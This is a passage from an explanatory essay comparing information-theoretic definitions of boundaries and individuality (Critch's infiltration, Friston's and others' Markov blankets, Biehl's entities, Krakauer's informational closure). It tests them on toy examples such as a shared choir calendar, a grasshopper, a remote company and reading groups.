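A small error means that the rule predicts the system well, and Critch warns against taking it to mean that the system decides well. A man who bets his wages on the same horse every Friday is easy to predict. But the fourth condition also requires the system's choices to keep the rule valid, and his may not, since he will behave differently once his money runs out. On this account, a system survives only as long as one rule continues to describe it, which requires low infiltration and choices that are "sufficiently self-preserving". The environment has a matching *situation rule*, which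 predicts the next environment and passive boundary without using the viscera. This rule fits perfectly only if exfiltration is zero. The system also needs surroundings that keep the situation rule valid, which Critch compares to a niche. He expects such systems to be common because those that perpetuate themselves last longer.

The condition excludes less than it seems to, because any function of the right form counts as a decision rule. "Stay as you are" is one such rule, and a boulder's behavior fits it for a very long time.

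### A friendship with a shared calendar

Jo and Kim sing in a choir together and keep a shared calendar. Its one entry, V, is the place of the next rehearsal, either the church or the school. The latest message they have read from the choirmaster, P, is equally likely to name either place. At each step they copy P into the calendar and send their babysitter a message, A, that repeats the entry as it stood at the start of the step.

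A prankster has the calendar's password. Before each step he tosses a fair coin to choose between church and school. He then decides at random, with a one in ten chance at each step, whether to overwrite the entry with the result. The coin belongs to E.

The entry already determines the next message to the babysitter, so A′ adds nothing to the calculation. What remains is the uncertainty about the next entry, without and with a look at the coin:

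- *Without the coin*: The entry matches the choirmaster's message on the 90% of steps when the prankster does nothing, and on half of the other 10%. That makes 95%, which leaves 0.286 bits of uncertainty.
- *With the coin*: Half the time the coin agrees with the message, so the entry will match whatever the prankster does, and no uncertainty remains. The other half of the time, the entry matches the message with 90% probability, which leaves 0.469 bits. The average is 0.234 bits.

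Infiltration is the difference, 0.286 − 0.234 = 0.052 bits per step. The best rule that ignores the coin assigns a 95% probability to the entry matching the message, and its error is also 0.052 bits. Assigning 90% instead would raise the error to 0.076 bits. If the prankster overwrote the entry at every step, infiltration would rise to 1 bit, the maximum for one entry with two options.

The choirmaster influences the calendar far more than the prankster does. Because the choirmaster remembers his messages, he and the calendar share 0.71 bits. The cluster index would count all of that against the friendship, as information shared with the outside. Infiltration counts none of it, because the information came in through P. This seems right, since reading messages hardly makes a friendship less of a being. But it also means that a prankster who forges the choirmaster's messages causes no infiltration,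 even if he repeatedly sends the friends to the wrong building. Davidad's difficulty with advertising is similar.

A prankster can escape detection without forging anything if he overwrites the entry with "school" at every step. The entry never varies, so there is no uncertainty for the environment to reduce, and infiltration is zero even though the friends have lost all control of their calendar. Critch computes his quantities over a probability distribution of whole histories of the world, so they can't detect a prankster who does the same thing in every one of those histories. Including histories in which he stays at home would reveal his influence, but someone would have to decide which histories are realistic. The alternative is to change his password and see what happens to the calendar, which is the kind of intervention that distinguished Ann and Ben from Cara and Dan.

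The calendar also greatly simplifies the friendship, whereas Critch's definition is for the world in full detail. (He mentions compressed variables as a topic for a later post.) Leaving out details of the environment can only lower the infiltration. If E also included the prankster's decision to act, anyone who knew E and the message would know the next entry for certain, and infiltration would be the whole 0.286 bits. So 0.052 bits is a lower bound, which is tolerable. Leaving out details of the boundary is worse, because it can raise or lower the figure. Suppose there is no prankster, and the choirmaster phones but the researcher has logged only texts. The entry then depends on something in the choirmaster's memory that no recorded message explains. This looks like 1 bit of infiltration, even though the information reached the friends through an ordinary phone call.

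The length of the time step can cause the same error. Critch didn't consider the choice of length crucial and thought it could wait for future work. Suppose again that there is no prankster. The choirmaster chooses a place at the first step, the friends read his message at the second and the calendar changes at the third. Infiltration is zero. If the researcher recorded only every other step, the choirmaster's decision would seem to affect the calendar directly, and infiltration would be 1 bit. The step must therefore be shorter than the time a message takes to get in, but a researcher who doesn't yet know where the boundary is can't know how long that takes. The delay τ in the previous section posed the same problem of scale.

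The result also depends on how the steps are combined. If the prankster overwrites the entry on a single known day each year, the maximum is 1 bit and the daily average is 0.003 bits. Critch allows either, so someone concerned about a single catastrophic breach can use the maximum, while the average shows how porous the friendship usually is.

Copying messages does not meet the fourth condition, because it does nothing to keep Jo and Kim's friendship going. But if they agree after each rehearsal to go to the next one together, their decisions do keep the arrangement going. If Kim stops reading the messages, the rule no longer describes the pair, and on Critch's account the shared being has begun to dissolve. This is a more exact version of the commenter's third premise, that members defend a group's membrane to the extent that they act to preserve the group.

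### Binding and separation

The group proposal and Critch's definition both rely on mutual information. In the proposal, high mutual information between the members makes them one being, while Critch's definition uses low conditional mutual information past the boundary to separate a being from its surroundings.

*Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI* (2026) applies the first use to AI systems. It computes the mutual information between the internal states of each pair of AI agents, and looks for coalitions whose members share a lot of information with each other and little with the rest. The paper warns that high mutual information can come from common input or shared labels as well as from direct interaction, which is the same problem as with the radio audience.

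Neither property implies the other. An example is two people on a floor with a left and a right side. Strangers each toss a coin every minute to decide which side to go to, while close friends toss one coin between them and walk there hand in hand. The floor is either in a sealed room or in a public square with a dense crowd. In the square, the crowd surges left or right at random, and one minute in five it carries a person to whichever side it is surging towards. It moves each stranger independently and the friends together. The people's locations and their plans for the next minute belong to V, and what other people say to them belongs to P.

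| Who and where | Shared between the two (bits) | Infiltration (bits per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Strangers in the sealed room | 0 | 0 |
| Friends in the sealed room | 1 | 0 |
| Strangers in the crowd | 0.001 | 0.20 |
| Friends in the crowd | 1 | 0.11 |

The strangers in the sealed room share no information despite having a perfect boundary, while the friends in the crowd each know exactly where the other is even though their boundary leaks. Infiltration is about twice as high for the strangers in the crowd as for the friends because the crowd can push the strangers in two separate places. Infiltration, like integration, therefore tends to grow with the number of people. Both figures for the crowd assume that P excludes shoves. If a shove counts as something the friends perceive, it becomes part of P and infiltration falls to zero.

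Strangers can form a group with a perfect boundary even without a sealed room. If each person has a perfect boundary, what Jo does next depends only on her own viscera and boundary, and the same is true of any stranger on another continent. For the group made up of these two people, V is both their viscera, A is everything they do and P is everything they perceive. The group's next step depends only on V, A and P, so its infiltration is zero, as long as chance affects each of them separately. Its exfiltration is zero too. The same reasoning covers any number of people, so all of the billion or so groups in a school class of thirty would have perfect boundaries, including the group of pupils whose surnames end in a vowel. The second and third conditions therefore can't make the selection that premise 5 requires.

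One can draw a group's boundary in more than one way, though, and this choice helps describe the earlier harm that individual membranes could hardly describe. The letters between the two sisters of the first section can belong to P, as part of what each sister perceives, or to V, as part of what goes on inside the pair. If they belong to V, someone who intercepts them acts directly on the inside of the group. The infiltration is then positive, provided that the interceptions vary in some way, even though neither sister's own boundary is breached.

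Requiring both a lot of shared information inside and little leakage past the boundary would still count the hundred radio listeners who follow the same coin as a shared being. Their integration is 52 bits, and their infiltration is zero because the broadcast reaches each of them through their ears. A stricter measure would count only the information that members still share once P is known. For the listeners this is zero, since the broadcast is in P. For Cara and Dan, the friends with the text message, it remains 0.32 bits, because a boundary drawn around the pair puts the text inside.

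This separates the outside cause from the friends' own message, which plain conditional mutual information could not do. But it depends on someone having already drawn the boundary around the pair. If we draw it around Cara alone, her text becomes part of A. We could try every possible boundary and keep those that score well, but this would require recording everything each candidate group perceives. Even then, the method would have to handle nested groups and unrelated extra members, as the cluster index did.

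### Friston's version

The neuroscientist Karl Friston arrived at a similar picture well before Critch. According to his *free energy principle*, a system with a Markov blanket can be described as if it were making approximate Bayesian inferences about the world outside. Friston divides the world into internal, active, sensory and external states, which match V, A, P and E. The missing arrows also match. According to *Is the free-energy principle a formal theory of semantics?* (2020), internal states don't directly affect sensory states, and external states don't directly affect active states.

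The older versions of Friston's theory differ from Critch's in when the separation has to hold. They require inside and outside to be independent given the blanket at a single moment, once the system has settled into a steady state:

I(V ; E | A, P) = 0

Critch's condition concerns the step from one moment to the next, and it can hold when the steady-state condition fails. Take the calendar without the prankster, and suppose that the choirmaster keeps a copy of his previous message in a notebook. At any moment the calendar and the notebook both show the previous message, which passed through the boundary earlier, while P already holds a new, unrelated one. Knowing P therefore doesn't reveal the previous message, so the calendar and notebook share 1 bit given the boundary, and the steady-state condition fails. Infiltration and exfiltration are still both zero, so Critch's condition holds.

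In *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium*, Aguilera, Poc-López and colleagues (2022) tested two models in which the inside and the outside affected each other only through a boundary. The first was a pair of linked Lorenz systems, small sets of equations with chaotic behaviour. From 10 million simulated runs, the researchers estimated the conditional mutual information between inside and outside given the boundary, which would be zero if the boundary were a Markov blanket. It was clearly above zero. Friston and his co-authors had earlier found a blanket only in a simplified approximation of this model, and had never claimed one for the exact system.

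The second model was a network of six two-state units, small enough to calculate exactly. The blanket was perfect when the units in each pair influenced each other equally, but it failed when the influences were unequal, as they are in most living things. The failure was generally larger the further the system was from equilibrium. Some writers have suggested that blankets appear in much larger systems, though Aguilera and colleagues call that speculation.

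Friston's colleagues have largely accepted the point about steady states. In *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*, Heins and Da Costa (2022) derived the conditions under which indirect coupling produces a blanket in systems with a Gaussian (bell-shaped) steady state. Others have applied the condition to whole histories instead of single moments. In *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022), Friston and his co-authors state that the histories of inside and outside are independent, given their starting points and the history of the blanket, if and only if neither directly affects the other. In the calendar example, anyone who has all the choirmaster's messages can work out both the calendar and the notebook, so the two share no further information. Beck and Ramstead (2025) also work with histories in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*,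 and they note that systems with this structure generally don't have a blanket in their steady state. Using histories brings Friston's version close to Critch's. Beck and Ramstead add that finding a blanket shows only that one can divide a system into two interacting parts, "and nothing else", which agrees with the result for the school class.

Conditioning on the wrong boundary variable can increase the information that inside and outside share. Pearson (2026), in *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray–Scott Spots?*, simulated a chemical mixture in which spots grow, divide, compete for food and die, rather like bacteria. He measured the concentration of one chemical in the core of each spot and in a ring just outside it, about 96,000 times. The two concentrations shared 0.11 bits of information. For the blanket, he used the flux, the net amount of each chemical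 crossing the spot's edge. Given the flux, the concentrations shared 0.19 bits, 73% more.

Pearson attributes the increase to flux depending on the difference between the concentrations on the two sides. Once that difference is fixed, a higher concentration inside requires a higher one outside. The café log in the previous section linked two independent strangers in the same way. When Pearson used the concentrations at the edge itself, the shared information fell to 0.09 bits, still far from zero. A band of the surrounding mixture about as thick as the spot's radius did separate the spot from everything beyond. He points out that a band of that thickness would do so in any medium where influence travels only short distances, whether or not it surrounds anything alive.

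Pearson tested the condition at single moments, so his result doesn't refute Critch. It does show that the outcome depends heavily on the choice of boundary variables, even for a clearly visible spot. He kept flux as his main choice throughout because trying other variables until one worked would have meant choosing the blanket to get the desired result. A friendship has many more variables to try, and the right set may change as the friends move about.

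Critch learned of the closest match only after his second draft, in a 2022 textbook that Friston wrote with Thomas Parr and Giovanni Pezzulo. It has a diagram nearly identical to his, and it also treats communities as having boundaries. He found the agreement encouraging. But he thinks it a "crucial mistake" to assume, as the textbook does, that living systems minimise free energy, for three reasons:

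- Many organisms settle for what is good enough and don't optimise anything.
- The assumption overlooks bargains by which organisms could together save energy and spend it on other goals of their own.
- Organisms probably exist because they tend to keep functioning as decision-makers, and not because they minimise how much the world surprises them.

He also found Friston's writing "somewhat inscrutable" about what counts as a decision, an inference or an action, so he started again from causal graphs.

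The first reason is weaker if Friston's principle is only an "as if" description. Pearson cites critics who argue that once someone has imposed a blanket on a system, they can redescribe almost any behaviour as inference. If these critics are right, an organism that settles for good enough is no counterexample, but the principle then does little to distinguish organisms from other systems. The third reason matters most for groups. To say that Jo and Kim's friendship minimises its surprise, one would first have to specify what model of the world the friendship has beyond Jo's and Kim's own models. Critch's condition requires only a rule that predicts what the pair will do, and anyone with access to the calendar can check whether the rule still predicts correctly.

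## Groups whose members move, scatter or overlap

Jo and Kim's calendar was an easy example because its entry is the same variable wherever the two friends are. A researcher who starts from raw records of places and movements has no such variable and must find the friends before drawing a boundary around them. A grasshopper, a company, and a woman with a job and a family show how hard this can be.

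A grasshopper in a meadow hops left or right, depending on where a shadow falls. The records describe the meadow patch by patch, so the grasshopper appears in them only as a change in what each patch contains.

The company has no office, and its ten employees work remotely from ten towns. Its only visible membranes are the employees' skins, which enclose things that aren't part of the company, such as toothaches and holiday plans, and leave out its files and bank account. If a fifth of the employees also leave each year and the company replaces them, about three of the original ten remain after five years. A boundary fixed around the original ten bodies would by then contain seven outsiders.

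Mira works for the company and lives with her husband and son. If the company and the family are both shared beings, she belongs to two at once. Critch's definition allows this because it applies to one boundary at a time. A boundary around the company puts Mira inside and her son in the environment, while a boundary around the family puts both of them inside and her colleagues in the environment.

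The definition works less well if we give each group only part of Mira. Suppose the school phones her when her son is ill, which happens on one morning in ten, and she then cancels an afternoon meeting that she otherwise always holds. If all of Mira is inside the company, the call comes in through her ears, so infiltration (influence that bypasses the proper channel) is zero. If only her thoughts about work are inside, her worry about her son belongs to the environment and acts directly on the company's interior. Infiltration is then 0.47 bits a day, which is all of the uncertainty about the meeting. So it is better to count all of Mira in both groups, but a method that sorts the world into separate beings can't do that.

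### The argument from the grasshopper

The AI safety researcher Abram Demski (2023), in *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets*, argued that no Markov blanket can follow an agent that moves. He credits the argument to Sam Eisenstat. It has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A graphical model, usually a causal one, represents the world. If the model resembles physics, its nodes are the properties of small regions of space at particular times.
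2. A Markov blanket is a set of these nodes that makes the nodes inside it independent of the nodes outside.
3. The set has to be the same in every history that the model allows.
4. An agent's movements depend on what happens to it, so it occupies different regions in different histories.
5. Therefore no blanket encloses all of the agent and nothing else.

The option of waiting to see which way the grasshopper hops and then drawing the blanket does not make Premise 3 too strict, because a blanket is a fact about probabilities. For someone who already knows the value of every node, nothing is uncertain, so all nodes are trivially independent and any set of them counts as a blanket.

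After one hop, the grasshopper could be in either of two patches. A blanket that leaves out both would lose it, but covering both means including a patch of empty air. After ten hops of one patch each, the grasshopper could be in any of 11 patches, so a blanket that is sure to contain it would also contain ten patches of air.

The argument doesn't affect things that stay still or move with predictable speed and direction. It does affect the company, because who works there in five years depends on who applies. It doesn't affect Mira's double membership, because two sets of nodes can overlap.

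Demski considered solving this by giving the agent its own node at each moment, wherever it goes, or even one node per neuron. But the modeller must already have recognised the agent as one coherent thing to build such a model, so the blanket no longer helps to find it. The calendar example used this solution, because Jo and Kim were in the model from the start.

Another LessWrong participant objected to the choice of nodes in premise 1. They argued that physics describes objects and treats position as a property of an object, so a hop changes one of the grasshopper's properties but not its boundary. Someone then asked how an AI system would locate these properties. That question raises Demski's difficulty again, because only someone who has already found the grasshopper can list its properties.

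### Boundaries as functions of the world state

In the comments, John Wentworth, another LessWrong writer, rejected premise 2. He called a set of nodes that cuts the graph in two a "structural" Markov blanket, and pointed out that the general definition is wider. Any random variable is a Markov blanket if knowing it makes one chunk of the world independent of another, and any function of the world's state is a random variable. The temperature of the grasshopper's skin is one such function. It has a value in every history, whichever patch the skin is in, so nobody has to choose a patch beforehand.

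Wentworth then gave the counterargument he had expected from Demski. If we don't know where the agent will be, we presumably don't know which function to use either, so the simplest version of the theory lacks an account of where the agent is. Demski rejected this, replying that someone can know that skin temperature, lighting and so on together form a blanket without knowing where the skin is. He no longer endorses his original argument. In an edit to the post, he explains that it unnecessarily assumed a blanket must relate nicely to a causal model, and he added "Unless they're non-causal; see comments" to the title.

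Demski is right that the function doesn't reveal the location, but Wentworth's worry still matters for finding agents. A function that returns the temperature of the grasshopper's skin has to contain a rule for telling skin from grass, and somebody must write that rule or search for it. Similarly, the function "what the person in each post knows" keeps up with staff changes only by reading the current names off the payroll, which is the company's own list of who belongs to it.

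A search would also find far too many blankets. The complete state of the inside is itself a function of the world's state, and once we know it, we can learn nothing more about the inside from the outside. The complete state of Mira's left shoe is therefore a perfect blanket between the shoe and the moon.

Critch had already allowed for boundaries of this general kind. One participant in Demski's thread noted that *«Boundaries», Part 3a* defines the boundary as a function of the world's state, so the boundary could be a string of ones and zeros that marks which patches belong to it at each moment. Demski wasn't sure how to define conditional independence when the choice of variables depends on the state, but he guessed that this proposal would be equivalent to Wentworth's.

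### What happens to inputs and outputs

After the reply, Demski and Eisenstat discussed a drawback of the wider definition of a blanket. The parts of a structural blanket come from a causal graph, so they have causes and effects, and one can say which parts carry influence in and which carry it out. An arbitrary function of the world's state isn't guaranteed to have these properties. Critch's definition depends on separating inward from outward influence, because it requires perceptions to differ from actions. Demski guessed that the wider definition might lose these causal properties.

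The light that reaches the grasshopper's eyes illustrates the loss. Suppose the insect is on dry grass in the sun, next to a wet patch in the shade. A researcher can darken its eyes by holding a hat over it or by carrying it to the shaded patch. Suppose both make the light equally dim, but the grasshopper hops 90% of the time under the hat and only 50% of the time in the shaded patch, because it hops less on wet grass. What it does when its eyes go dark then depends on how they were darkened, so it's unclear what it would mean to call the light an input.

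The same thing happens with the company. One can change its tone on the phone by training the receptionist or hiring a different one, who may also forget to pass on messages.

A commenter suggested repairing this by building a second causal model from the higher-level variables and requiring it to agree with the detailed one. Every intervention in the detailed model would have to correspond to one in the higher-level model, with matching results. The light fails this test until we add the wetness of the ground as another variable, which gives the moving boundary a causal meaning again. But checking that the models agree requires a causal model of the detailed world, and nobody has one for families or companies.

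Scott Garrabrant had run into the same trade-off a year earlier. In his comments on Critch's post, he wrote that the interior, the boundary and the environment should be features of the world rather than sets of nodes. He added that his own theory of such features, finite factored sets, could not yet handle the direction of information flow.

### Whether a blanket marks a real boundary

Even a blanket that follows its agent perfectly might only be a feature of someone's model. Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues (2022) raise this objection to Friston's work in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, and it also applies to groups. They distinguish two concepts that share the name "Markov blanket", a term Judea Pearl introduced. A *Pearl blanket* is a set of variables in a statistical model that is enough to predict another variable. A *Friston blanket* is supposed to be a boundary in the world,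 through which a system senses and acts.

They illustrate statistical inference with a person who knocks on a watermelon to judge whether it is ripe. If ripeness affects firmness in one model, and firmness affects the sound, then firmness is a Pearl blanket between ripeness and sound. A second modeller who leaves firmness out has no such blanket, although the melon is the same. Similarly, an accountant who models the company's payments might find a blanket at the bank account, and an engineer who models its messages might find one at the mail server. Both could be right about their own variables without having found the edge of the company.

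Bruineberg and colleagues conclude that anyone who wants to settle where an organism or a mind ends must either keep to the original concept of a Markov blanket, which is harmless but can't settle the question, or add premises about what is real. With added premises, the conclusion rests mostly on them and doesn't follow from the mathematics alone. Aguilera and Buckley (2022), in *Recurrent, nonequilibrium systems and the Markov blanket assumption*, trace the intuition behind blankets to networks without loops or time. A company has both, because its prices affect its orders and its orders affect next month's prices.

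One of the several dozen commentaries published with the paper replies that nobody should expect a general theory of agents to yield a single boundary, and that needing extra assumptions doesn't make the theory arbitrary or a mere tool. Mira's case supports the first claim. Her family and her company can both have real boundaries, and a theory that gave her only one would be wrong about her. Whether the second claim holds depends on the assumptions. An assumption is respectable if it applies to every system alike and the researcher states it before seeing the data, but not if it already contains the answer, as the payroll does.

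The philosopher Andy Clark also argues for multiple boundaries in *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket*. He disagrees with Jakob Hohwy, who puts the edge of the mind at the senses and the outgoing motor signals. Clark holds that the blankets in living things nest inside one another and can change while the organism carries on, as when a caterpillar becomes a butterfly. He cites an experiment in which Botox injections stiffened people's faces and slowed their reading of emotional sentences. An explanation of their reading speed therefore has to include the face as well as the brain.

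Clark says that a theorist's choice of which boundaries to stress reflects the theorist's interests and projects. This view poses little difficulty for a philosopher of mind, but it is awkward for the group proposal. If it also applies to groups, a psychologist will study the family and an economist the company, and neither choice will be based on the metric that premise 5 requires.

### Patterns across space and time

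Demski's argument concerned sets of variables, which Martin Biehl had abandoned five years earlier as a way to define agents. In *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, Biehl (2018) sets three conditions for any definition of an *entity*, his word for a candidate agent. An entity must be able to have several parts, move from one variable to another over time, and appear in different places in different histories. A fixed set of variables fails the last two conditions, as the grasshopper shows.

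Biehl therefore defines entities as *spatiotemporal patterns*. A pattern is a set of variables and the specific values they take, such as "grasshopper in patch 40 at noon and in patch 41 a minute later". If the insect hops the other way, that is a different pattern, and no single set of variables has to cover both.

This also avoids a weakness in methods that look at one moment at a time. They find the structures present at each step and then have to match them with those at the next. Matching usually works until two similar structures collide. The standard example is the glider, a small shape that crawls across the grid in the Game of Life, a simple computer simulation. When two gliders collide and one emerges, filters that highlight gliders don't identify which of the two it is, if either. Biehl sees the same problem in Friston's account of living organisms, at least as Friston stated it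 in 2013.

Biehl's test for an entity is that every part must make every other part more probable. The intuition is that partial organisms are much rarer than whole ones, so half a grasshopper is good evidence that the other half is nearby. To measure this, he splits the pattern into blocks and computes

score of a split = log₂ [ p(whole pattern) / product of p(block) ]

He calls this *specific local integration*. It is the same comparison that integration uses, but for one particular outcome instead of averaged over all outcomes. The pattern's final score is its lowest score over all possible splits, so one loosely attached part is enough to lower it. A pattern with a positive final score is an entity.

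For example, a single grasshopper might live on a ring of 100 patches. It is equally likely to start in any patch, and every minute it hops one patch left or right with equal probability.

| Pattern | Probability relative to independent blocks | Final score (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Grasshopper in patch 40, then in patch 41 | 50 times | 5.64 |
| Grasshopper in patch 40, then in patch 39 | 50 times | 5.64 |
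| Grasshopper in patch 40, then air in patch 41 | 0.51 times | −0.99 |
| Grasshopper in patch 40, then in patch 41, with air in patch 70 | 1.01 times, at the weakest split | 0.014 |

The method handles the grasshopper well. Both possible hops get a high score, and the patch the insect might have entered but didn't gets a negative one. The last row gives reason for caution, however, because seeing the grasshopper elsewhere makes it slightly more certain that patch 70 is empty. Even a pattern that includes this distant air therefore counts as an entity, although barely.

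The definition can also accommodate the company and Mira. A pattern may be spread over ten towns and include one accountant until March and her successor from April. Two patterns may share a part, so Mira on Tuesday can be part of both the company and the family. But to tell whether either pattern would score highly, somebody would have to know the probability of every combination of its parts.

Common causes remain a problem. Ann and Ben, the strangers who followed the same radio broadcast, are both in the park on 41% of days, compared with the 25% expected if their visits were independent. This gives a score of 0.71 bits, so they count as an entity. On a day when only Ann is in the park, the score is −1.47 bits and they don't. Cara and Dan, who are friends, get the same scores as the strangers, so they would stop counting as an entity whenever Cara went to the park and Dan stayed at home.

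Biehl acknowledges that the calculation is infeasible for large systems without significant approximations, and his worked examples have just two variables with two values each. The difficulty is the number of ways to split a pattern, which is 115,974 for a pattern of ten parts and about 52 trillion for one of twenty.

### A boundary that comes in degrees

Possati (2025), in *Markov Blanket Density and Free Energy Minimization*, also considers one moment at a time, but treats a boundary as a matter of degree. He assigns every point in space a *Markov blanket density* between 0 and 1, which measures how close the inside and outside are to being independent, given a local blanket around that point. A density of 1 means complete independence, and below 1 some information gets across. Possati describes agents as tending to move towards lower density, where they are more closely coupled to their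 surroundings.

Treating separateness as a matter of degree suits some cases that a sharp boundary handles badly. A reader of Critch's post asked how a theory of boundaries should treat a baby, which has no boundary before conception, grows inside its mother and gradually becomes a separate person. A density could rise as the child becomes more separate. It could also be higher for a party at midnight than when the guests are arriving and the party is less separate from the street.

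Possati claims that inference across the boundary is impossible when the density is 1, which is harder to accept. Without the prankster, Jo and Kim's calendar has a perfect boundary by Critch's measure, yet they learn from it what the choirmaster wants each week.

Possati hopes to cover distributed and multi-agent systems, but the density as defined would help only partly with the three cases. The values change as the grasshopper moves, but they don't establish that the insect in patch 41 is the one that was in patch 40. The remote company would show up as ten unconnected places in ten towns. A single number at the place where Mira sits can't show that she belongs to two groups. One could compute separate maps for the family and the company, since the density is relative to an observer and a scale of observation. But somebody would have to choose those scales, which the group proposal was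 meant to avoid.

### Labels that change over time

Beck and Ramstead's algorithm is the most developed attempt to follow a moving boundary. They object that requiring a fixed Markov blanket excludes flames and waves, which pass through matter without keeping it, and includes too much else, since any stretch of an unlit fuse has such a blanket. Clark quotes Friston's 2013 remark that a candle flame can't have a Markov blanket, because escaping gas destroys every pattern of molecules almost at once. Beck and Ramstead reply that a flame has a blanket that moves.

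Their algorithm starts with measurements of many small elements over time, such as the temperature at each point along a fuse. At each moment, it labels each element as one of three types: inside, boundary or environment. For each label, a few hidden variables summarise what the elements are doing together. Two rules make the result a blanket. The summaries of the inside and the environment can affect each other only through the summary of the boundary, and an element must be part of the boundary before it can go from inside to environment. The algorithm adjusts the labels and the summaries in turn until they settle. The researchers ran it at least ten times on each data set and kept the run with the best score, which rewards accuracy and simplicity.

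The burning fuse simulation covered 200 flames, with 200 locations recorded at 800 moments. The algorithm usually labelled the flame as the inside and the zones just ahead of it and behind it as the boundary, and the labels moved along the fuse with the fire. When one flame went out, its labels disappeared. Like the grasshopper's problem, this one involves something that travels through fixed places, and the method handles it. Some runs labelled the burned part of the fuse as the object, but those runs had lower scores.

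Two results were common for Newton's cradle, the desk toy with five hanging balls. In the more frequent one, the object was whichever balls were swinging, on either side, and the resting balls were the environment. In the other, the resting balls were the boundary between an object on one side and an environment on the other. An older method, which used fixed blankets based on the forces between the balls, found one object centred on the middle ball however the balls moved.

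Employees can come and go as burning fuel does, so changes of staff are no obstacle in principle. The company's scattered offices needn't be one either, because a blanket can be in several pieces. Beck and Ramstead's explanation of this point is faulty, though. They state in a diagram caption that the intersection of any two blankets is a blanket, and a commenter on Demski's post made a similar claim. A reply gave a counterexample, a three-by-three grid whose arrows all point right or down. The blankets of the two top corners share only the node between those corners, which doesn't separate either corner from the node below it. Combining the two blankets does work, because the resulting four nodes separate both corners from the bottom row. One can combine the blankets of any ten people in the same way, whether they are colleagues or strangers.

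There are already too many possible blankets, and allowing them to move adds many more. Beck and Ramstead select among them by Occam's razor, preferring the labels that give the simplest description of the whole system. They admit that this requires them to "step outside of the logic of the FEP" (the free energy principle). The selection therefore depends on an added premise, as Bruineberg and colleagues would expect, though the premise is general and stated in advance. Beck and Ramstead do not claim that the resulting objects have metaphysical significance, only that good labels are useful for prediction and data compression.

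The researchers still had to make other choices. Their last test was a simulation in which particles that attract and repel one another form something like a cell. They allowed for 11 objects, gave each one a two-dimensional summary for its inside and another for its boundary, and restricted the summaries in a way that encouraged compact objects. That restriction would make the method less likely to identify a company spread over ten towns as one object.

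Mira can't belong to both her company and her family at once, because the algorithm allows each element only one label at a time. She could be part of the company until five o'clock and part of the family afterwards, but when the school phones during a meeting, she has to be in one or the other. Treating her work messages and her calls from home as separate elements would help, but the researcher would then have to decide which messages are which, and a text that reads "running late, start without me" could go to either group.

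In the cell simulation, the algorithm found five objects, but two of them, a simple membrane and a more complex one, were the same membrane before and after it grew whip-like arms. The algorithm also gave the nucleus a new label after the nucleus tightened. This follows from how Beck and Ramstead define types of object. Two objects are of the same type if their boundaries behave alike over time, whatever is inside. The company would still be the same type of object if it replaced all its staff and treated its customers exactly as before. If the same ten people stopped selling insurance and started a dance school, it would become a different type. A family would also change type once its children had grown up.

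## Individuals as systems that predict their own future

A flame moving along a fuse and a company that keeps replacing its staff are both fairly predictable from one moment to the next, even though their material changes. *The information theory of individuality* (Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues, 2020) builds on this predictability, defining an individual as an aggregate that carries information from its own past into its own future. Skins and cell walls help some individuals last, but a thing can be an individual without either.

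The researchers wanted to avoid the usual biological criteria because they fail in familiar cases. Most worker ants never reproduce, a virus needs its host's machinery to copy itself, and a human body contains roughly as many microbes as human cells. Under the theory, individuality can therefore come in degrees, appear at any level and be nested. The researchers imagine visitors to another planet who need a procedure for finding individuals while knowing almost nothing about the local life. This is close to what premise 5 of the group proposal requires. In Quanta Magazine's *What Is an Individual?*, David Krakauer includes companies, cities and even theories among the possible individuals, so a friendship could be a candidate.

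### Dividing up a prediction

Let S be the present state of the candidate individual, E the present state of everything else in the data, and S′ the candidate's next state. Someone who knows both S and E has this much information about S′:

I(S,E ; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | S,E)

To find out how much of it comes from the candidate itself, we can look at S first and then see what E adds. Subtracting H(S′ | S) and adding it back gives

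I(S,E ; S′) = [H(S′) − H(S′ | S)] + [H(S′ | S) − H(S′ | S,E)]
= I(S′ ; S) + I(S′ ; E | S)

We can equally well look at E first, and the same steps with H(S′ | E) give

I(S,E ; S′) = I(S′ ; E) + I(S′ ; S | E)

Three of these terms matter for the theory:

- *Autonomy*, A* = I(S′ ; S), is how well the candidate's present state predicts its own next state.
- The alternative measure of autonomy, A = I(S′ ; S | E), is how much the candidate's state adds for someone who already knows the environment.
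- *Non-closure*, nC = I(S′ ; E | S), is how much the environment adds for someone who already knows the candidate's state. When it is zero, the candidate is informationally closed.

Non-closure (nC) is the transfer entropy from the environment to the candidate. It resembles Critch's infiltration, but it counts perception as outside influence. Without the prankster, Jo and Kim's calendar had no infiltration. But if S includes the passive boundary, nC is 1 bit per step, because the friends couldn't have predicted the choirmaster's new messages from their own state.

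Since the two divisions add up to the same total, A* + nC = I(S′ ; E) + A, and therefore

A* − A = I(S′ ; E) − nC

Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014) called this difference *non-trivial informational closure* in an earlier version of the theory, the preprint *The Information Theory of Individuality*. It is large when the environment's present state predicts the candidate's next state well but adds little once the candidate's own present state is known.

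### Four reading groups

Suppose a town's reading group and film club each meet weekly in either the pub or the library. S is where the reading group met this week, E is where the film club met this week, and S′ is where the reading group will meet next week. To get probabilities, imagine the same arrangement in thousands of towns. This week each club is equally likely to be in either place, and their locations are independent except in the towns with a matching group.

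| Reading group | Where it meets next | A* | A | nC | A* − A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settled | Where it met this week | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Copying | Where the film club met this week | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Matching | Both clubs are in the same place and stay there | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Switching | The other place if the film club was in the pub, otherwise the same place | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

In every row, someone who knows where both clubs are can predict the reading group's next meeting with certainty, so there is always exactly 1 bit of information to divide up. The switching group follows an exclusive-or (XOR) rule, as the tandem riders do, so neither club's location alone predicts anything.

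The settled group and the matching group are both closed. The settled group has nothing to do with the film club, a case that *Information Closure Theory of Consciousness* calls trivial. The film club's location perfectly predicts the matching group's next meeting, but the matching group is still closed because its own location already contains that information.

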